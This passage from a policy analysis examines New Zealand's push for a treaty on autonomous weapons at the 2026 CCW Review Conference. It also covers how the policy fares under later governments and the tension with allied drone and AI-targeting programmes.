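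New Zealand's most serious loss was a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that the final text had failed to include this ban, which New Zealand had sought in almost the same words. In den Bosch's account suggests that part of the idea survived in a weaker form among the measures for reducing risk, since these depend on people being able to understand a weapon's likely effects. France and Spain thought the two-tier structure had survived, but Cuba disagreed.

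On the preparatory committee's opening day, New Zealand's delegate called the coming Review Conference an "important crossroads", according to the United Nations' transcript of that session (2026). The next day New Zealand said it would have preferred a stronger outcome in several areas but thought the elements in the text were enough to begin negotiating, including on the points the GGE had failed to settle. It wanted a clear mandate to negotiate an instrument with both prohibitions and regulations, and said renewing the existing mandate "would not be adequate". It still favoured a binding instrument but was flexible about how to organise the talks.

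In October New Zealand went further and formally proposed negotiations on a new CCW protocol, together with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. Under the terms described in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), an expert group open to all would meet in Geneva for 25 days in 2027, over three sessions, and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven countries wanted negotiators to build on the September elements and did not propose particular bans.

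The proposal is the strongest evidence that New Zealand had become one of the leaders. New Zealand was one of its seven authors, whereas a year earlier it had been one of 42 signatories. The proposal also included a timetable, which the 2021 Cabinet minute had lacked. The timetable was very ambitious, given that the GGE had needed 30 days over three years to agree on non-binding elements.

### The Seventh Review Conference

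The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference decides by consensus, so their support was not enough to adopt one.

According to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings during the week. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. On the last night negotiators argued for hours over a few words, finishing after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Members promised further talks to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien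 Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The seven countries had asked for a protocol by the end of 2027. Instead, the GGE will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether its text should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. If the group keeps to consensus, a single opponent can prevent it from recommending a treaty. Compared with the December 2021 mandate, though, members now have an agreed set of elements, a drafting task and a date.

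### Whether to leave the CCW

After the conference, some observers and former military officers told Reuters that governments should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Campaigners had been making that case to New Zealand since 2021.

At the September preparatory meeting, Singapore gave perhaps the best argument for staying in the CCW. Its delegate said a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most able to build and use these weapons did not join. Those countries are members of the CCW, which also has military lawyers and engineers who know the subject. Russia and the United States praised the CCW too, though their praise may be self-interested, because both can block anything they dislike there. But South Africa and Brazil also preferred the CCW, even though they wanted a treaty. South Africa feared that parallel talks would deepen the divisions between governments.

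The same membership is also an argument for leaving. The military powers' presence is useful only if they may eventually accept binding rules, and after more than twelve years of talks, Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Panama complained that some members were using consensus as a veto. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol 13 no 5* (2025) describes how some states had avoided real debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, and suggests this was one reason it was hard to find anyone willing to chair the Review Conference.

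Meetings also take up small foreign ministries' time and money. Panama proposed that if members only renewed the old mandate, they should meet for at most five days a year. It also wanted to explore using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. Supporters of negotiations already have that majority, so they could force a conference, but by custom members would still need consensus to adopt a protocol there.

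New Zealand knows from the landmine and cluster munition treaties that negotiating outside the CCW can work, but some states have since turned away from those treaties. In its 2025 First Committee statement, New Zealand regretted that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had withdrawn from one or both of them, and that Ukraine had claimed to suspend the landmine ban while fighting Russia. Countries that felt threatened by a neighbour outside the treaties no longer wanted to be bound by them. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would face the same problem. A CCW protocol might too, since states can withdraw from it or never join.

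Much depends on how many governments would join a breakaway conference. The roughly 100 that want binding rules have not all agreed to negotiate outside the CCW. The 42 that signed in 2025 offered to negotiate "within the CCW", and France, one of the most important of them, said in September 2026 that it could accept less than a negotiating mandate if consensus required it. A breakaway conference could easily begin with far fewer than 100 countries and without most of NATO.

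Cabinet left New Zealand free to use other forums, but its October proposal was for a CCW protocol. Blanchard and Goussac recommend that anyone who wants an instrument, in any forum, build on the rolling text. If New Zealand eventually supported a move out of the CCW, negotiators could use the work done in Geneva by starting from the June 2026 draft, which still contained the requirements on predictability and traceability.

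## The policy under new governments and closer defence ties

In early 2023, little more than a year after Twyford announced the policy, Chris Hipkins replaced Ardern as prime minister and Foreign Minister Nanaia Mahuta took over the disarmament brief from Twyford. Labour lost the election that October, and a coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First replaced it. The policy's aims survived both changes. Defence policy has tested them more, because New Zealand's closest military partners are investing heavily in autonomous weapons and its own forces want to be able to fight alongside those partners.

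### The coalition keeps the policy

The coalition did not appoint a disarmament minister. Todd McClay, an associate foreign minister, oversaw the subject instead. According to Phil Pennington (2025) of RNZ, this was the second time a National-led government had downgraded the post. Peters, who had relied on existing law in 2019, returned as foreign minister. The government still reconfirmed the 2021 position in January 2024, as RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024) reported that May.

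MFAT then wrote the policy into its disarmament strategy for 2024–2026. Autonomous weapons are the last of its seven objectives and share a priority area with outer space, while nuclear disarmament remains the "top disarmament priority". In the objective, MFAT commits only to "effective multilateral rules and limits", but in the accompanying text it repeats its commitment to legally binding measures. In 2021 Twyford had seen no evidence of fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but by early 2024 MFAT wrote that "we are beginning to see their deployment". It also warned that limited resources would force it to choose where to put its effort.

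### The working group

The expert group that was supposed to develop the policy was one of the first things to end. MFAT had set it up in 2022 with officials from the ministry, the armed forces and the police, and eight outside experts in law, computing and other fields. MFAT planned four one-day online meetings a year, at which officials could test their views on the experts. The group could have worked on questions Cabinet had left open, such as how much human control is "sufficient".

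In July 2024 MFAT emailed members to say it had decided to "formally pause" the group because of "resourcing constraints". One member, Tom Gregory of Auckland University, was unconvinced. He pointed out in RNZ's *Killer robot advisory group shut down at 'critical time'* (2024) that members received a tiny daily payment and met only online. The ministry admitted that these payments were the group's only financial cost. Gregory also said that members had heard nothing from MFAT for months before the email.

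McClay instead said that MFAT had paused the meetings because international progress was disappointingly slow. This explanation is weaker than the ministry's, because the group's job was to work out New Zealand's own position, which officials could do at their own pace, and the GGE had just started its most detailed drafting. The ministry's explanation is more believable than Gregory allowed, since MFAT also had to chair and service the meetings, and staff time can run short even when meetings cost little. In August 2026, a month before the GGE agreed on its elements, MFAT still described the meetings on its website as "currently paused".

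Both McClay and the ministry insisted that the pause did not change the issue's priority. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher and a member of a global commission on military AI, disagreed, telling Pennington in March 2025 that New Zealand had become "less and less engaged". It had sent one person to each of two international summits on military AI, compared with about six from Australia, and, unlike its intelligence partners, had endorsed neither summit's conclusions. Twyford, by then Labour's disarmament spokesperson, saw no evidence that the government was making the issue a priority. McClay replied that "New Zealand's voice is clear" and that, with so many initiatives on military AI, the government was concentrating on the UN and a US-led declaration.

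New Zealand's part in the October 2026 proposal for treaty negotiations suggests that McClay was at least partly right. The pause probably did more harm at home. In a 2026 reply to an information request, the NZDF said it had no doctrine to guide drone development, so it was testing armed drones without a published account of how the policy applied to them.

### The 2026 election

New Zealanders voted on 7 November 2026, nine days before the Review Conference opened. The final count on 27 November gave the coalition 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, and the centrist Opportunity Party won seven, according to MacManus's *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (2026). Labour's side could not reach a majority even with Opportunity's support. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon would need Opportunity to stay in power,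 according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

During the campaign, Luxon had repeatedly ruled out working with Opportunity. As caretaker prime minister he opened formal negotiations with the party and said they would take "as long as it takes", according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026). Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, did not rule out another election. By 1 December she and Luxon had held a "constructive" meeting, but Chapman (2026) noted in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* that several of Opportunity's demands contradict those of ACT and New Zealand First.

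The treaty policy will probably survive under any likely government, since Labour wrote it and National kept it. The parties differ more about what the armed forces should buy. In October Labour's defence spokesperson, Damien O'Connor, said that Labour would not support buying lethal autonomous weapons and would back efforts to ban them. He also wanted to re-examine the whole defence plan and several recent agreements with the United States and NATO. This comes from News Wire's *Labour rejects Ukraine drone offer, questions $12bn defence plan* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting. That review looks unlikely because Labour is unable to form a government.

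### Allies and industry

The Canterbury academics Moses, Ford and Troath had predicted in 2021 that military ties and the technology industry would limit New Zealand's ambition. Writing in The Conversation, they added that Western pressure to take a stronger stand against China made officials even less likely to risk a quarrel with defence partners. They thought it premature to hope for another "anti-nuclear moment". They wrote that a national law might expose a lack of serious commitment, but that the same interests would resist it. They wanted the government to start by finding out what New Zealand's companies and universities were developing, and which autonomous systems Australia and the United States were likely to deploy.

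The industrial part of the argument has become stronger since then, because the government is now a customer as well as a regulator. In February 2026 it announced trials of 14 air, land and sea drones from Syos Aerospace, a Mount Maunganui company. RNZ (2026) reported that Ukraine uses the company's drones and that the company hopes to help develop drones to accompany British attack helicopters, with roles that include finding and striking targets. A strict treaty might now reduce exports that New Zealand is spending public money to encourage.

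Australia is the most difficult partner because it is New Zealand's only formal military ally. In *What will Australia's pursuit of 'killer robots' do to the trans-Tasman alliance?*, Troath (2022) described how Australia had prioritised robotic and autonomous systems since 2016. It was developing the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed combat aircraft, as well as three kinds of very large underwater vehicle. It hoped to keep a technological lead over China with a small force, put fewer soldiers in danger and sell the aircraft abroad.

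Troath compared this with the older dispute over nuclear propulsion. Australia can plan around New Zealand's ban on nuclear-powered ships because the ban is well understood. It is less clear which autonomous weapons New Zealand objects to, so the allies could misunderstand each other at a bad moment. She urged both governments to clarify their positions before Australia finished its defence review in March 2023. The vagueness also helps New Zealand's diplomats, though she did not discuss this. They can campaign for a ban without naming an ally's weapon, at least until the ally wants to use that weapon in a joint operation.

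### AUKUS and shared networks

AUKUS, the pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, soon made the problem more concrete. Its best-known project is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part, Pillar Two, covers other advanced technology, including AI and autonomy. In 2023 the partners asked New Zealand to consider joining Pillar Two. That year the three countries tested swarms of AI-enabled drones in Britain, using them to detect and track military targets. A promotional film showed the drones exchanging data with armed aircraft and tanks and updating their AI in flight. A swarm that only finds and tracks targets is not an autonomous weapon under New Zealand's definition, but it would become part of one if it were connected to a gun that fires without human approval.

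The NZDF would not say whether it had sent anyone to watch. The government told RNZ, in *New Zealand faces dilemma over AUKUS 'replicator' drone swarm plans* (2023), that it was "not clear what it would mean to be involved" in the pact. Labour's defence minister, Andrew Little, expected to buy more drones but said that "user-operated drones and autonomous military systems are not the same thing". Moses found the official position increasingly "murky" because the government was determined to remain interoperable with three countries that were all investing in autonomy.

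New Zealand was still outside Pillar Two in February 2026, but it had made separate arrangements to develop similar technology with its Five Eyes partners (the three AUKUS countries and Canada, with which it shares intelligence). In March 2025 its forces took part in Project Convergence, a US Army exercise on combining soldiers with machines. *NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting* (2026), an RNZ story carried by the Otago Daily Times in July 2026, reported that New Zealand had joined Project Arcadia, a shared battlefield command system meant to let the Five Eyes countries attack at the speeds seen in the Iran war. Defence Minister Chris Penk's office described it more modestly, as an upgrade to existing communications that would make sharing information easier. Ministers had not yet approved the funding.

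The academics' fear that partners would shut New Zealand out has not come true. New Zealand helped to lead the push for treaty negotiations in the same year that it joined Arcadia. But this is weak evidence that leading the push does not harm its defence ties, because no treaty yet restricts what its partners can do.

### The US-led declaration

Early in 2024 New Zealand endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States had launched the year before. It is a voluntary statement of good practice. Endorsing states agree, among other things, to take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI lawful. They also agree to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train users and test systems for their intended purpose. They should be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The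 declaration covers all military AI, not only weapons. It does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each target.

MFAT calls the declaration an interim measure because it sees voluntary agreements as a way to share good practice and build norms "on the path towards" binding rules. This makes some sense, because a treaty would probably also require testing, training and senior oversight for the autonomous weapons it permitted, so armies that adopt these practices now would have less to change later. But the United States, the declaration's main sponsor, opposes binding rules and may well regard the declaration as the final step. The declaration's practical value to New Zealand therefore depends mostly on whether partners carry out the testing and oversight they have promised.

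### What the forces expect to use

In the January 2024 briefing to ministers, officials wrote that machine learning had made autonomous weapons potentially much more mobile and lethal, and that human oversight was needed to apply the law and hold people to account. But they also said that New Zealand had to preserve its access to technology relevant to national security and "interoperability with security partners". The ministry confirmed in its April 2025 submission to the UN, *New Zealand: Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, that the NZDF intended to pursue AI for interoperability.

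The New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *2025 Defence Capability Plan* (2025) backed this with $12 billion of planned spending over four years. The plan includes uncrewed surveillance vessels, long-range drones, defences against drones and "enhanced strike capabilities". New Zealand and Australia are also to form a more integrated "Anzac" force, with more equipment in common. Much of the new equipment is not weaponry. A boat that steers itself while watching for illegal fishing, for example, is autonomous but does not attack anything. The planned defences against drones could work more like the Phalanx gun, since a crew facing many small drones might not have time to approve every shot.

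In RNZ's *'There should always be a human in charge'* (2025), Defence Minister Judith Collins ruled out drones that "use AI to go around hunting people". Taken literally, this was stricter than Cabinet's policy and close to the campaigners' proposed ban on weapons that target people. But she said it in an interview, and the NZDF would not tell RNZ whether it had a policy on using drones. Angela Woodward, an arms control specialist and former member of MFAT's working group, was reassured that people would still make the targeting decisions. Marianne Hanson of the University of Queensland saw a "slippery slope" towards tolerating autonomous lethal systems.

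Project Longreach, a plan to buy one-way strike drones for up to $300 million, will probably be the first purchase to test Collins's promise. In the July 2026 release *Defence Force to modernise with strike drones*, Penk said the government wanted "human-operated, non-autonomous systems". By November the NZDF was describing the drones to industry as autonomous, according to News Wire's *New Zealand Defence Force plans to have kamikaze drones in service* (2026), another AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting. Asked about the change, the NZDF said decisions on the use of force "would remain under human direction and control".

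The two descriptions may be compatible. If an operator enters the position of a particular building and the drone navigates there itself, a person has chosen the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon under New Zealand's definition. If the operator sends it to search a stretch of coast for anything that looks like a missile launcher, the drone selects the target. Allowing this would be most tempting at long range, where an enemy may jam the radio link and a mobile launcher may have moved before the drone arrives. "Human direction" could mean either arrangement, so buyers would need to specify which one they mean. The NZDF wants the drones in service by October 2027, but the next government will have to approve them.

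In a briefing to Parliament about the world after 2035, defence officials wrote that algorithms would increasingly detect, classify and rank targets, "shifting the human role to verification and authorisation". RNZ's *'Machines will play an increasing role in targeting'* (2026) reported that the officials considered targeting systems integrated with those of partners "non-negotiable" for forces that want to work together. The officials stressed that the briefing was not a shopping list, and that machines should decide without human analysis only where this was lawful and ethically sensible.

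This future could largely fall outside the treaty New Zealand wants, because its definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems that propose targets for a person to approve, even if the person almost always agrees within seconds.

### Regulation and interoperability

Successive governments have said that New Zealand can regulate autonomous weapons and still work with its partners. In 2023 MFAT defended both aims in one statement, calling work with partners on defence capability "an integral part" of national security. Little said that New Zealand's position was "well understood" and that what other countries bought was "a matter for them".

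The two aims are compatible in principle. New Zealand wants to ban only weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and its partners say they will obey the law, so a partner that keeps its word would have no banned weapons. But each partner decides for itself whether a weapon is lawful. RNZ noted that US policy permits lethal autonomous weapons and requires "appropriate human judgement" over the use of force. An American lawyer might decide that launching a swarm involves enough judgement, while a New Zealand lawyer might want someone to confirm what the swarm attacks. Defence officials seem to have foreseen this problem, since they warned in a 2026 briefing of difficult trade-offs if "partner positions begin to deviate from international norms".

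This could be hard in a joint naval operation. Suppose a New Zealand frigate detects a group of vessels and sends their positions to a shared command network. An American commander then launches drones that pick their own targets from the group, and New Zealand considers the drones too unpredictable to be lawful. The frigate's data would have helped start the attack, even though the frigate had not fired. At the speed Arcadia is meant to reach, nobody on board would have time to ask Wellington, so the government would have to decide in advance which data its forces may share and for what purpose. Project Longreach raises the reverse problem, because the NZDF's briefing shows the project's drones connected to an American command system. When RNZ asked whether New Zealand would keep sovereign control of them, the NZDF said only that their use would be subject to government direction and the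 law.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions lets its members fight alongside countries that have not joined, even if those countries might use cluster munitions. Members may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is entirely the members' own. Negotiators could copy this rule into a treaty on autonomous weapons, and New Zealand would probably need something like it if the United States did not join. But asking for a cluster bomb is a distinct act. When forces share a network, the same radar data may guide both a lawful missile and a banned drone, so it would be much harder to tell who had requested which weapon.

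Buying weapons could create a less obvious conflict between the policy and closer defence ties. Where New Zealand firms have nothing suitable, the Ministry of Defence intends to look for proven systems that partners, including Australia, already use. An Australian drone might have one mode in which an operator selects the target and another in which the drone does. New Zealand could buy it and forbid the second mode, much as a captain can keep the Phalanx out of automatic mode. Its forces would then have the same drone as the Australians but could not use it in the same way, so commanders would need to plan for the difference before a joint operation began.
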